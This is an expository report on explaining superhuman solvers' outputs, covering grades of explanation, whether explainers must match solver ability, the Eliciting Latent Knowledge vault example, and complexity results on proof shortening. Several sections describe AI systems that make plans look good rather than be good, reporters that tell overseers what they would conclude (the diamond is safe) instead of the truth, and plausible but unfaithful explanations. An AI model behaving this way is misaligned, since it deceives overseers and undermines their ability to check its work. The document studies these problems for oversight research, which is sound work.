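# Explaining the outputs of superhuman solvers to people, and how capable the explainer must be

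## What a solver returns and what counts as explaining it

Computer programs now find mathematical proofs, engineering designs and game moves that no person had found, and some of these results are correct but nearly unreadable. A *solver* is a system that produces such results, often better than any person can. An *explainer* is a person or program that turns a result into something people can understand, such as a mathematician, a chess commentator or a second program. People have long had to explain hard results, but the author of a human proof normally understood it and could answer readers' questions. With a solver, there may be nobody to ask. People disagree about whether the explainer must be nearly as capable as the solver, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as an explanation.

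### Proofs, designs and moves

A formal proof is a proof in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. Lean is such a language, and Mathlib is its main shared library, a large body of machine-checked definitions and theorems that a new proof can cite instead of starting from nothing. The checking program is small on purpose, as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes, so that people can audit it. The proofs need not be small. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard description of a flowing fluid, can break down in finite time. Some ten thousand software agents produced it in eighty-eight hours, as Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, recounts. It ran to 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean, and when he wrote, soon afterwards, nobody had publicly claimed to have read it all. (The Riemann hypothesis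 proof of November 2026 came as code alone.)

Designs have looser standards of correctness than proofs. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) imagine asking a very capable AI to design a mass transit system for a new city. The AI returns a plan with metrics and arguments, but no program can certify the plan the way Lean certifies a theorem. Instead, people run the AI on invented city data and judge the plans it produces.

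In games, the output is a move or a line of moves. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move that no human would have recommended. That move, the 37th of the game, turned the game in AlphaGo's favor. Such programs rely on *tree search*, which examines the branching continuations of a position and picks the move whose branches look best. They learn to judge positions largely through *self-play*, playing many games against themselves. AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero learned from the rules alone, and chess grandmasters have since studied concepts taken from it.

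### Checking an output without understanding it

Verifying an output means establishing that it is correct, which requires no insight into why. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proving, argues that an unreadable machine-checked proof carries only one bit of information, verified or not verified. This understates how much that bit can be worth. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026), a mathematician who often uses language models in his research, argues that knowing a statement is true can have enormous value whether or not the proof illuminates anything. But if an AI settled a question in his field that had bothered him for years, he would not consider the work done until he could see why the answer was true.

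This complaint long predates AI. Aristotle distinguished demonstrations "of the fact" from demonstrations "of the reasoned fact", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* traces the debate, from antiquity to the present, over which kind mathematics supplies. In 1908 Poincaré asked whether understanding a proof means checking each inference in turn. He answered that most people also want to know why the inferences come in that order and no other. Wolfgang Haken and Kenneth Appel proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 by having a computer check nearly two thousand configurations. Haken remarked that the computer could also print the full formal proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?"

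Verification also covers less than people tend to assume. Lean establishes that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but that statement may not be the one anybody meant. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in natural numbers when n is greater than 2. If the formal version lets the natural numbers begin at 0, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and Lean will certify that the theorem is false. Somebody therefore has to understand the formal statement, even if nobody understands the proof. Compiled proofs can also be incomplete. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs from one test setting because they used a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result.

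### Why it is correct, and how the solver found it

Someone who asks for an explanation of an output may want to know why it is correct, such as why the theorem holds or why the move wins. Or they may want to know how the solver found it, meaning what inside the system led to this output rather than another. This report calls these the why-correct question and the how-found question.

The reason a solver chose an output can have nothing in common with the reason the output is good. A chess engine may choose a knight move because its search scored several million positions and this move came out slightly ahead. The move may be good because it stops a mating attack. Both explanations are true, but only the second helps a player.

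Research on AI explanation calls an explanation *plausible* if it convinces its audience and *faithful* if it gives the real reasons, but which reasons count as real depends on the question being asked. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as accuracy about the model's own reasoning, so a faithful explanation in this sense answers the how-found question. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) warns against confusing faithfulness with a sound argument for the answer. A commentary on a chess engine's move, for example, can be right about why the move is good and wrong about how the engine chose it. Mathematicians who ask for an explanation usually want an answer to the why-correct question. For that question, a faithful explanation gives the reasons that make the output work, without which the argument would fail or the move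 would lose.

A plausible explanation can still fail on either count. The commentator who praises the knight move for controlling the centre may convince every listener but miss the mating attack. A program's statement that it weighed the king's safety may be just as persuasive, even if the program computed nothing of the kind. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge reads a convincing account of why a program rated a defendant likely to reoffend, and believes that it describes the program's reasoning.

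At least in mathematics, it is easier to test whether an explanation is faithful to what makes the result true than whether it is faithful to the solver. One can drop a hypothesis and see what fails, or write the supposed key step in Lean and let the computer check it. There is no comparable test for faithfulness to the solver. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats validating it as an open problem, because researchers cannot observe the decision process directly and use proxies that rest on different assumptions. Matching the network's answers is not enough to show faithfulness, since *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates explanations that produce the same outputs as a network from explanations whose steps match its internal mechanism. Even a perfectly faithful explanation can be useless.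 A neural network is a composition of functions, and Camburu observes that one could print the entire chain for any given output without helping anyone understand it.

Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, argues that understanding a proof involves seeing how somebody could have discovered it, which is different from knowing how the solver actually found it. An explainer can therefore supply a sensible route to the proof that the solver never took, and a reader who wants to understand the theorem loses nothing.

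### Grades of explanation

Avigad's two proofs of a small theorem show how explanations differ in what they provide. The theorem is that if two whole numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For example, 5 is 2² + 1² and 13 is 3² + 2², and their product, 65, is 8² + 1².

The lowest grade is a bare *certificate*, which here is the identity (a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)². A computer confirms it by multiplying out both sides. A reader who has only the certificate knows that the theorem is true.

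A *transcription* restates the check in ordinary language without reorganising it. For this proof, the steps are to multiply out the brackets, subtract and add 2abcd, and regroup the terms into two squares. The reader can then explain individual steps, such as why the extra terms do no harm (they cancel), but not why anyone would think of adding them. Avigad says that this proof leaves the result mysterious although it needs only school algebra. Transcribing a formal proof is relatively easy to automate, according to *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026), but the prose remains as "certification-oriented" as the code it came from.

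A *restructured argument* introduces lemmas, which are intermediate statements proved once and then reused. Let i be a square root of −1 and define the norm of a + bi as a² + b². The lemma here is that the norm of a product equals the product of the norms. The norms are exactly the sums of two squares, so the theorem follows in one line. A reader at this grade can summarise the proof and identify the part that the rest depends on.

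Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, treats this kind of reorganisation as compression. For his doctoral thesis in the 1980s he built a system that rewrote computer programs until it recognised familiar patterns from a library, then replaced each pattern with what amounted to a subroutine call. He hoped that the shorter program would be easier to understand, and he now suggests judging proofs partly by their size relative to a shared library, whose contents are not counted. The relevant library is whatever the reader already knows. For the two-squares theorem, the proof by norms is one line for a number theorist, but it is the longer proof for someone who has never met complex numbers, because that reader also needs the definitions and the lemma.

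The next kind of explanation gives the *reason* the lemma holds. Swapping i and −i throughout a calculation leaves it valid, so swapping them in a product gives the same result as swapping them in each factor and then multiplying. The lemma follows because the norm of a number is that number times its swapped version. A reader who knows this reason can also tell whether the argument still works when the theorem is changed. If a² + b² becomes a² + 2b², the square root of −2 can replace i, and the theorem survives. For sums of three squares, no matching number system is readily available, so the argument fails. The theorem also fails in this case, since 3 (1 + 1 + 1) and 5 (4 + 1 + 0) are sums of three squares but their product, 15, is not. Someone with only the transcription would have to redo the algebra from scratch in both cases.

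The highest grade is a *concept the reader can apply to new cases*. For example, the equation a² − 2b² = 1 has the whole-number solution a = 3, b = 2. A reader who understands norms will recognize a² − 2b² as the norm of a + b√2, square 3 + 2√2 to get 17 + 12√2, and read off another solution, a = 17, b = 12, which works because 289 − 288 = 1. Repeated squaring gives infinitely many more.

The same grades apply to games and, less neatly, to designs:

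| Grade | What it looks like for a chess move | Test of the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | The move, with a line of play that the engine scores as winning | Run the check |
| Transcription | The main variations, move by move, in words | Answer questions about individual steps |
| Restructured argument | The variations grouped under a few threats | Summarise, and say what depends on what |
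| Reason that does the work | The one threat that makes the move good | Predict what happens if a piece stands elsewhere |
| Applicable concept | A pattern that recurs in other games | Find good moves in new positions |

Education researchers have used tests much like these for some time. *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics* (Mejia-Ramos, Fuller, Weber and colleagues, 2012) assesses whether students understand a proof's individual statements and also its high-level ideas, modules and methods. It suggests, for example, giving students a bad choice of some quantity in the proof and asking why the argument would then fail. Results at one grade are weak evidence about the next. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) linked written proofs to their Lean counterparts, so readers could try steps on concrete examples and trace which steps depend on which. Participants then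 wrote descriptions of the proofs, and an instructor preferred these to descriptions written with a chatbot's help. That is decent evidence about summarising, but not about whether participants could have solved anything new.

Philosophers would object that predicting the effect of a change is a fallible sign of having the reason. For example, if we could not arrange our stamps in a nine-by-nine square, we would not have 81 of them, but the fact that 9 × 9 = 81 does not explain why we have 81 stamps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreement on which such tests suffice, or on whether explanatory proofs share any general pattern. Avigad avoids this problem by treating understanding as a set of abilities, which we can examine without first settling what explanation is. Idrissi doubts that all proofs can be ranked from good to bad, since a long, ugly proof and a short, conceptual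 one may accomplish different things. The grades rank what a reader takes away, so the same page may give a specialist the reason but give a student only a transcription.

### A solver that knows nothing about its readers

One system could both find a proof and write it up. Kumar and Garrabrant give a reason for wanting a separate explainer, though they do not propose one. If an AI that designs a transit plan has learned what people approve of, it can make the plan look good to planners by designing either a good plan or an appealing one. Where those differ, the planners can't tell by inspecting the plan which they have received. If the system knows about transport but nothing about what impresses planners, a plan that looks good is more likely to be good. They compare the danger to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, whose marks rise but become a worse measure of what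 the student knows. They also worry that a system with an accurate model of people is close to one that can manipulate them.

The remedy would be a *human-blind* solver, built without any model of people. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that blindness comes in degrees, because a transit system is for human passengers and even abstract puzzles carry traces of whoever set them. AlphaZero is close to fully blind. A language model that writes Lean is not, since it learned from human text, but its training may push it in that direction because, as Gamburd points out, the checker's verdict does not depend on whether anyone can read the proof. AlphaProof, DeepMind's Lean-based prover, solved problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but according to Klowden and Tao its proofs contained numerous redundant or inexplicable steps.

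A solver with no knowledge of people cannot choose a helpful lemma, skip a routine case or pick a telling example, because each choice depends on what the reader knows. The explainer must make these choices instead, so it needs enough knowledge of the subject to find the reasons and enough knowledge of people to convey them. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tried a version of this division of labour, though for the sake of accuracy rather than independent audits. A translator model learned to convert a fixed solver's solutions into a form that a verifier could check, which improved legibility without reducing the system's accuracy. The improvement was qualitative, and the paper left measuring it with human readers to future work.

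The split does not remove the original worry, because the explainer now contains a model of people. Jacovi and Goldberg single out a separate text generator trained on human explanations as a case where plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. For a theorem the damage is limited, because a false explanation of why it holds does not change Lean's verdict. A transit plan has no such check. If the planners judge it mainly by the explanation, an explainer that has learned to produce explanations they like can undo the independence that the blind solver provided.

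## The argument that an explainer must match the solver, and the replies

A human-blind solver leaves the explainer to find the reasons, and it is natural to suspect that only somebody about as good as the solver could find them. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. A faithful explanation states the considerations that make the output good.
2. Nobody can state those considerations without recognising them.
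3. In general, recognising them takes the ability that found the output.

The explainer must therefore be nearly as competent as the solver. If so, a superhuman solver needs a nearly superhuman explainer, and splitting the work between two systems helps people very little.

The argument concerns only the why-correct question, since people could answer the how-found question from a log of the search without recognising anything. The qualifier "in general" is also needed, because amateurs explain some grandmaster moves well. The argument therefore has to be about outputs near the limit of what the solver can do.

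### Predicting a move and giving a reason for it

A better-known argument of this kind concerns prediction. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI, quotes the editor's reply: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) applies the same idea to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves.

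This is hard to dispute, but a predictor has to name the move in advance, while an explainer already has it on the board. Someone could also predict a move without understanding the reasons for it. A reader who commented on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* pointed out that a person could in principle work through Deep Blue's computations by hand. That person would predict every move but might never learn what any of them was for. Conversely, a player can see why a sacrifice works once somebody else has made it, even if they had no chance of finding it themselves. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves either, but they knew the criterion it used to choose them, and they could predict the result of a game better than the individual moves.

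Even an observer who predicts badly can learn something from a surprise. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky notes that he would guess the same moves for Kasparov as for a lesser grandmaster, because in both cases he can only look for the best move he can find himself. Arbital describes a hypothetical player, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random according to the probabilities an observer assigns to Deep Blue's moves. The observer predicts both players equally well, but an unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while one by Deep Blue is probably strong for a reason the observer has missed. So an explainer much weaker than the solver can at least tell which moves have a reason worth looking for.

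Prediction matters as a test of explanations. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) scores methods of explaining language models by how much the explanations improve predictions of a model's behaviour on new inputs. An explanation that let its reader predict every move a chess engine makes would make the reader as strong as the engine. Yudkowsky's remark therefore implies a limit on how much of a solver a weaker reader can absorb, but no such limit for a single move. Someone who learns that the knight move stopped a mating attack can predict a few more moves in similar positions and still be a much weaker player than the engine.

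### Starting from the answer

The obvious reply to the argument is that an explainer has the answer as well as the question, while a solver has only the question. Working out the reasoning that leads to a known answer is often easier than finding the answer. In *RAVR*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. They took 50 hard questions that the model had failed in all eight attempts, gave it the correct answers, and asked it to produce the reasoning. GPT-5, a stronger model, judged the reasoning and accepted it in more than half the cases.

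They also give a short derivation of why this should happen. Let *z* be a line of reasoning that the model might write for a question *x*. Let *s*(*z*) be the probability that the model gives the correct answer *y* after writing *z*, and let *μ* be the average of *s*(*z*) over everything it might write unaided. Bayes' rule then gives

P(*z* | *x*, *y*) = (*s*(*z*) / *μ*) × P(*z* | *x*).

Knowing the answer weights each line of reasoning by how likely it is to lead there. Suppose that one line in a hundred is good and leads to the answer 90% of the time, while the rest do so 1% of the time. A line chosen at random then leads to the answer about 1.9% of the time, and knowing the answer raises the share of good lines from 1% to about 48%.

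The formula also limits how much knowing the answer can help. Because it multiplies probabilities, a line of reasoning that the model would never write stays at zero, so the answer can only increase ability the explainer already has. Also, *s*(*z*) is high for any reasoning that leads to the right answer, including a bad argument that happens to end there. The same worry applies to the experiment, because the prompt told the model to write as if it were discovering the answer for the first time, with no hint that it had seen it. Such instructions encourage plausible explanations, and although the judge applied strict criteria for coherence, some of the accepted reasoning may still be rationalisation.

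An explainer that has the answer may also still have to search for the reasoning behind it. In *Learning from Repaired Reasoning*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave a somewhat larger model, Qwen3-4B, a complete worked solution to each of 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its accuracy rose from 71.7% to 99.2%. They then had another language model look for responses that took over a necessary step or the final answer without deriving or checking it. With those responses counted as failures, accuracy fell to 75.8%. Results on the 2025 problems were similar (67.5%, 98.3% and 73.3%). One response raises the question of where the number 56 in a counting argument comes from, leaves it unanswered, and accepts the number "since the reference solution says this is the case".

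The filtered figure probably understates what the model could explain, because it penalises a model for not rederiving a step, and a model given the solution has little reason to rederive even the steps it could have managed alone. But nearly a quarter of all the 2024 responses reached the right answer with a gap in the reasoning, and an explainer working from a machine proof can easily leave the same kind of gap. It restates the steps it understands, accepts the hard one, and produces a fluent transcription that omits the reason the proof works. In the two-squares theorem, norms explain the algebraic identity but do not appear in it, so someone who does not know about norms has to search for the explanation. Searching for a shorter or better-organised proof can be computationally hard even when a correct proof is already available.

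An example from Yudkowsky seems harder for the reply to handle. People in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they lacked the physics to see why it would work, so even a complete answer can be opaque. But the example assumes that nobody explains the device or switches it on. An ordinary science teacher could tell them how compressing and expanding a fluid moves heat out of a room, although very few science teachers could have invented the air conditioner. Recognising the reasons takes some knowledge in this case, but much less than inventing the device.

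### Passing on what the explainer does not grasp

An explainer may not need to recognise the solver's reasons. A chess coach who cannot say why an engine chooses a certain pawn structure can still collect ten positions in which the engine chose it and ten similar ones in which it did not, and a good student may see what the first ten have in common. Researchers have taught grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero in roughly this way, by choosing positions that show a concept clearly. The coach needs a test for good examples, such as whether students who study them then choose better moves in new positions, but can apply this test without understanding the concept.

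This is a counterexample to the idea that explaining requires recognising, but it works only if the student can recognise the pattern. If the student then plays better but cannot put the pattern into words, nobody has stated the considerations that make the move good, so the coach has taught something without giving a faithful explanation in the sense the argument uses. A coach who does not grasp the concept also cannot tell whether the student has learned it or something else that happens to fit the examples, and must use the engine to check the student's answers on new positions.

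### What can stand in for ability

Access to the solver's internals or its search is the most direct substitute for matching its ability. Suppose a program multiplies two large primes and outputs the product. Recovering the primes from the product is far harder than multiplying them, but anybody who sees the program's working can read them off. Arbital's *Informed oversight* adds that an overseer can fail to judge an agent's work even when the overseer is more intelligent, so matching the solver is not sufficient either. Access weakens the claim that recognising the reasons for an output takes the ability that found it, provided the solver represents those reasons somewhere and the explainer can read them.

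A solver's weights may be difficult to read. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on explaining neural networks, observes that AlphaZero is fully determined by a random seed and a short program containing the rules of the game and the learning procedure. Reading that program wouldn't help a player understand any particular move. ARC also points out that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled to hide everything about it except its inputs and outputs. If a network's finished weights were like that, inspecting them would be hopeless, so ARC proposes to watch structure form in the network during training. Experiments disagree about whether language models have useful access to their own workings. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models explained themselves better than other, more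 capable models could explain them, while *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage.

Questioning the solver helps even if it cannot talk. A commentator can take a bishop off the board, have the engine re-evaluate the position, and see whether the recommended move still wins. Because the engine does the evaluation, the commentator needs only enough skill to choose what to change. This too weakens the link between recognising a reason and being able to find the move. If the solver can answer in words, the explainer also has less need to recognise reasons, because it can relay answers it does not fully follow, but those answers have to be honest. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, considers training an agent on an overseer's approval of its action plus a measure of how informative its explanation is. These two sources of reward conflict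 when a good explanation would make the action look worse.

An explainer with a mechanical checker such as Lean can guess a thousand lemmas, most of them useless, and use the checker to reject the false ones and confirm which of the others imply the theorem. The explainer does not need the insight to find the right lemma on the first try, so the checker also weakens the claim that recognizing the right lemma requires the solver's ability. However, Lean does not identify which of the surviving lemmas is the reason the theorem holds.

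The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to define explanations so precisely that a program could verify them, which would make finding one a search problem. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* conjectures that this search need take no more computation than finding and running the model. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, is an apparent obstacle. The rules fit in perhaps 200 bits, but explaining a regularity in the grid's behavior may require describing a pattern of 250 cells, so an explanation can be larger than the thing it explains. The reply is that such a pattern affects the grid noticeably only if it often arises by chance, in which case a search about as long as the simulation should find it too. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's director, Paul Christiano, gives less than even odds to the general conjecture that explaining a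 phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Success would not necessarily give people explanations they could understand, because ARC expects those to be significantly harder to find than explanations of any kind.

A person who works through Deep Blue's computations on paper has the program's competence in one sense, but is impractically slow. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) give a more useful case in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, where they imagine that aliens hand us the code of the simulation we live in. Discovering its rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but by running and inspecting the code, we might work out how it corresponds to everyday objects in a few years. A slow explainer could therefore come to understand what only a much faster one could have discovered in the same time, which again weakens the claim that recognition requires the solver's ability.

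An explainer can also cost more to train than the solver. For example, a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does might well cost much more than a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. If so, the parity argument understates how capable the explainer must be.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

One could try to avoid these difficulties by training an explainer on answers that people approve of. The report by Christiano and colleagues is largely about why this might fail. In their example, an AI operates a vault that guards a diamond. A network called the predictor uses a camera's view and a planned sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show. A search then picks a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and a plan might look good because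 it puts a fake picture in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must represent the fake in some form. So the designers add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

The reporter they want is a *direct translator*, which converts what the predictor represents into people's terms. The predictor might record what occupies each point in space, while people think of the diamond as in the vault or in a robber's bag. The translator finds the diamond's coordinates and reports which description fits. Training might instead produce a *human simulator*, which reports what a person would conclude from the predicted video and the actions. Given the fake picture, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while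 the simulator reports that it is safe.

Training does not separate the simulator from the translator because they give identical answers to every training question. People supplied answers only where they could tell what had happened, so in those cases what a person would conclude matches what happened. If some of those answers are wrong, training favors the simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes while the translator is penalized for answering correctly. This does not show that training would produce the simulator. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter would emerge, and they want a method that works in the worst case.

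The same ambiguity affects a commentator on Go. A commentator that translates the engine's reasons and one that predicts what a professional would say will write much the same thing about moves that professionals understand. They may write completely different things about a move like AlphaGo's move 37, and the people approving the commentary cannot tell which kind they are reading. Predicting what a professional would say requires only professional ability, so an audience's satisfaction with a modest explainer is poor evidence against the parity argument.

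Harder training questions are of limited help. A person could secretly tamper with the camera, using one of a hundred known weaknesses, and then correctly label a case that would fool other observers. But a simulator that checks for all hundred weaknesses would still answer these questions correctly, and would later fail on tampering that relies on physics nobody knows. Another idea is to prefer the simpler reporter, which seems to be the translator. It only needs to locate a few human concepts in the predictor, whereas the simulator needs a model of how people reason about everything.

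A preference for simplicity selects the translator only while the predictor's concepts are close to ours. The simulator's size depends on people and stays fixed, but the translator must grow as the predictor's concepts move further from ours. A translator can easily count the people in a room if the predictor represents the world as solid objects. Counting them is harder if the predictor uses molecules, harder again with atoms, and harder still with fields. At some point the translator becomes more complex than the simulator, and a preference for simplicity selects the simulator. Christiano and colleagues admit that this physical example is unrealistic and cannot continue indefinitely, though they think other mismatches could have the same effect. They see more promise in limiting computation, because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done.

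Later proposals have run into similar trouble. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a simulator would otherwise ignore that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* objects that a simulator could use the state as a random seed to choose among the stories that fit the video. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under several labelled qualities of oversight, in the hope that it will behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching. This requires the model to extrapolate to a better evaluator than any that trained it, where the translator and the simulator can give different answers.

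If how hard a solver is to explain depends on how far its concepts are from people's, the solver's competence is only a rough guide to how capable its explainer must be. An engine that beats everyone by searching familiar ideas more deeply may be easy to explain. Yudkowsky notes that a program less competent than people can also be unpredictable, because it searches a part of the space that people handle badly.

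Even a perfect direct translator would leave some outputs unexplained. Christiano and colleagues consider only questions that already mean something to the person asking. For example, if an AI attributes influenza to viruses and its overseers attribute it to bad air, Christiano and colleagues do not require the AI to teach the overseers about germs. A proof may likewise depend on a concept that no mathematician has, and it can't be translated into the reader's terms until someone has taught the reader that concept.

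## What complexity theory says about shortening and explaining proofs

Complexity theory studies how fast the work a task requires grows with the size of its input, so it can describe how much work some of the steps between a certificate and an explanation take. One easy step is transcription, in which a program prints, for each line of a formal proof, the rule and the earlier lines that justify it. The work grows roughly in proportion to the proof's length, but so does the output. At one sentence per line and twenty sentences per page, the 616,000 lines of Lean behind the Navier–Stokes result would fill about 30,000 pages.

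Finding a shorter or better-organised proof can be as hard as finding the first one, or harder. The pigeonhole principle is the standard example of how much a certificate can differ from an explanation.

### Eleven pigeons in ten holes

The pigeonhole principle is that n + 1 pigeons cannot sit in n holes if no hole takes more than one. To give this to a solver, people write it as *clauses*, which are lists of true-or-false statements joined by "or". Each pigeon gets a clause stating that it sits in hole 1 or hole 2 and so on. Each pair of pigeons also gets a clause for every hole, stating that at least one of the two is not in it. Three pigeons and two holes take nine clauses, which are written out in slides from the University of Maryland. For n holes there are (n + 1) + n × n(n + 1)/2 clauses, and UBC's *SAT instances of the Pigeon Hole Problem* lists 561 clauses on 110 variables for ten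 holes. The principle holds because no choice of true and false satisfies every clause.

*Resolution* is a proof system with a single rule: from "A or x" and "B or not x", derive "A or B". For example, "pigeon 1 is in hole 1 or hole 2" and "pigeon 1 or pigeon 2 is not in hole 1" together give "pigeon 1 is in hole 2, or pigeon 2 is not in hole 1". A *refutation* applies the rule until it reaches the empty clause, which is a contradiction. The case of three pigeons is easy. If pigeon 1 takes hole 1, the other two must share hole 2, and if it takes hole 2, they must share hole 1. In 1985, Armin Haken proved that the length of the shortest resolution refutation of the pigeonhole principle grows exponentially with n.

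Stephen Cook had already found a way around this in 1976, using *extended resolution*, which allows a proof to define new variables. His proof removes the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in the removed hole, it moves to the hole the removed pigeon had occupied. For each remaining pigeon and hole, Cook defines a variable that is true if the pigeon was already in that hole, or if it was in the last hole and the last pigeon was in that hole. Resolution then derives the pigeonhole clauses for the new variables, with one fewer pigeon and one fewer hole, and the proof repeats the step until two pigeons have to share one hole.

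In *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle*, Grosof, Zhang and Heule (2022) report that Cook's proof adds 3,685 clauses for ten holes, while their hand-built refinement adds 2,092. They also ran two leading *SAT solvers*, programs that either find an assignment satisfying a set of clauses or prove that none exists. On pigeonhole formulas, these solvers essentially search only for resolution proofs. The solvers' proofs grew exponentially and were far longer than Cook's once n passed 10.

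A person would say that there are more pigeons than holes. No line of a resolution refutation contains this idea, because each line is only about which pigeon sits in which hole. A transcription of the refutation would be exponentially long and still omit the reason. Cook's proof does contain a reason, though a different one, which is that removing a pigeon and a hole leaves the same problem. This reason appears in a definition that the checker treats like any other line. According to *The Cook-Reckhow definition* (2019), Samuel Buss formalised counting in a *Frege system*, a textbook-style system for propositional logic, and so found proofs of polynomial size, meaning that their length is at most a fixed power of n.

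Whoever explains the solver's refutation must first notice that the 561 clauses about pigeons and holes are about numbers, and then supply the counting argument. This takes much less computation than the refutation did, but no amount of skill at resolution would enable the explainer to do it.

### How much lemmas save

Cook's definitions shorten his proof much as lemmas shorten ordinary mathematics. Proof theorists call the use of a lemma a *cut*, and Gerhard Gentzen showed how to remove the cuts from any proof in his sequent calculus, a standard formal system. Removing them can make a proof exponentially longer in propositional logic, as *Making proofs without Modus Ponens* explains, and the growth can be far worse in predicate logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists".

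Statman proved the precise result in 1979, and Orevkov found similar growth in 1982. *Unsound Inferences Make Proofs Shorter* (2016) describes Statman's family of statements, numbered by i. Their proofs have size polynomial in i when lemmas are allowed, but without lemmas the shortest proofs eventually outgrow every tower of exponentials of fixed height, such as 2^(2^(2^i)). *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) recounts a single example that George Boolos gave in 1984. His inference takes a few pages to derive with a handful of lemmas, but any derivation in a standard lemma-free system is unimaginably long.

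Without lemmas, a solver cannot write down a proof of such a statement, and an explainer cannot write down an explanation. So any proof that reaches an explainer either already has lemmas or proves a statement that is manageable without them. The theorem does not imply that the lemmas that save the most space mean anything to a person, or that they are hard to recover. *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (2014) gives an algorithm that adds lemmas to a long proof by finding a compact grammar for the terms the proof substitutes for its variables. On one family of statements, where every lemma-free proof is longer than 2^n, the algorithm produces proofs whose length grows linearly with n. But it needs the exponentially long proof as input, and that proof has to be very regular.

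### Finding a shorter proof

Complexity theorists usually measure how hard it is to find short proofs in general against *NP*, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a program can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has such a method, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

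*Minimum Propositional Proof Length Is NP-Hard to Linearly Approximate* (Alekhnovich, Buss and colleagues, 2000) proves that, if that conjecture holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−o(1))) of the shortest proof's length. Here n is the size of the input, and the o(1) term shrinks to zero as n grows, so the factor grows faster than any fixed power of log n. The result covers resolution, all Frege systems, and the sequent calculus with or without cuts. It also holds when the algorithm is given a proof to shorten, as an explainer would be.

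The argument uses a circuit of "and" and "or" gates and the problem of finding the fewest inputs that must be switched on to turn on the output. Even approximating this number is hard. The argument translates the circuit into clauses so that each input used adds a fixed number of steps, say 1,000, to a refutation. If five inputs are enough, there is a refutation of about 5,000 steps, while one that uses fifty inputs takes about 50,000. Anybody who could reliably shorten long refutations to near the minimum could also solve the circuit problem.

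So presumably no efficient program can shorten every proof to near its minimum length. This is weaker evidence for the parity argument than it looks, because the solver did not have to find the shortest proof either. A shorter proof is also not necessarily clearer, since the short refutation in this construction consists of the same dull chains as the long one, only fewer.

A proof system is *automatizable* if some algorithm, given only a formula, finds a refutation in time polynomial in the size of the formula plus the length of its shortest refutation. *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* (Atserias and Müller, 2019) proves that resolution is not automatizable unless P = NP. The proof converts a formula F into a new formula of size r that states, roughly, that F has a short refutation. Ignoring small corrections to the exponents, the new formula has a refutation of about r steps if F is satisfiable,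 but needs at least about 2^√r steps if F is unsatisfiable. Telling the two cases apart is NP-hard.

This limits solvers more than explainers. The theorem does not rule out an explainer that already has an exponentially long refutation and spends time in proportion to its length. The short refutations are also easy to explain to anyone who sees the trick, which is that F has a solution and so cannot be refuted. They use a satisfying assignment of F to find something true in each line of the supposed refutation, until they reach the last line, which is empty and so contains nothing true.

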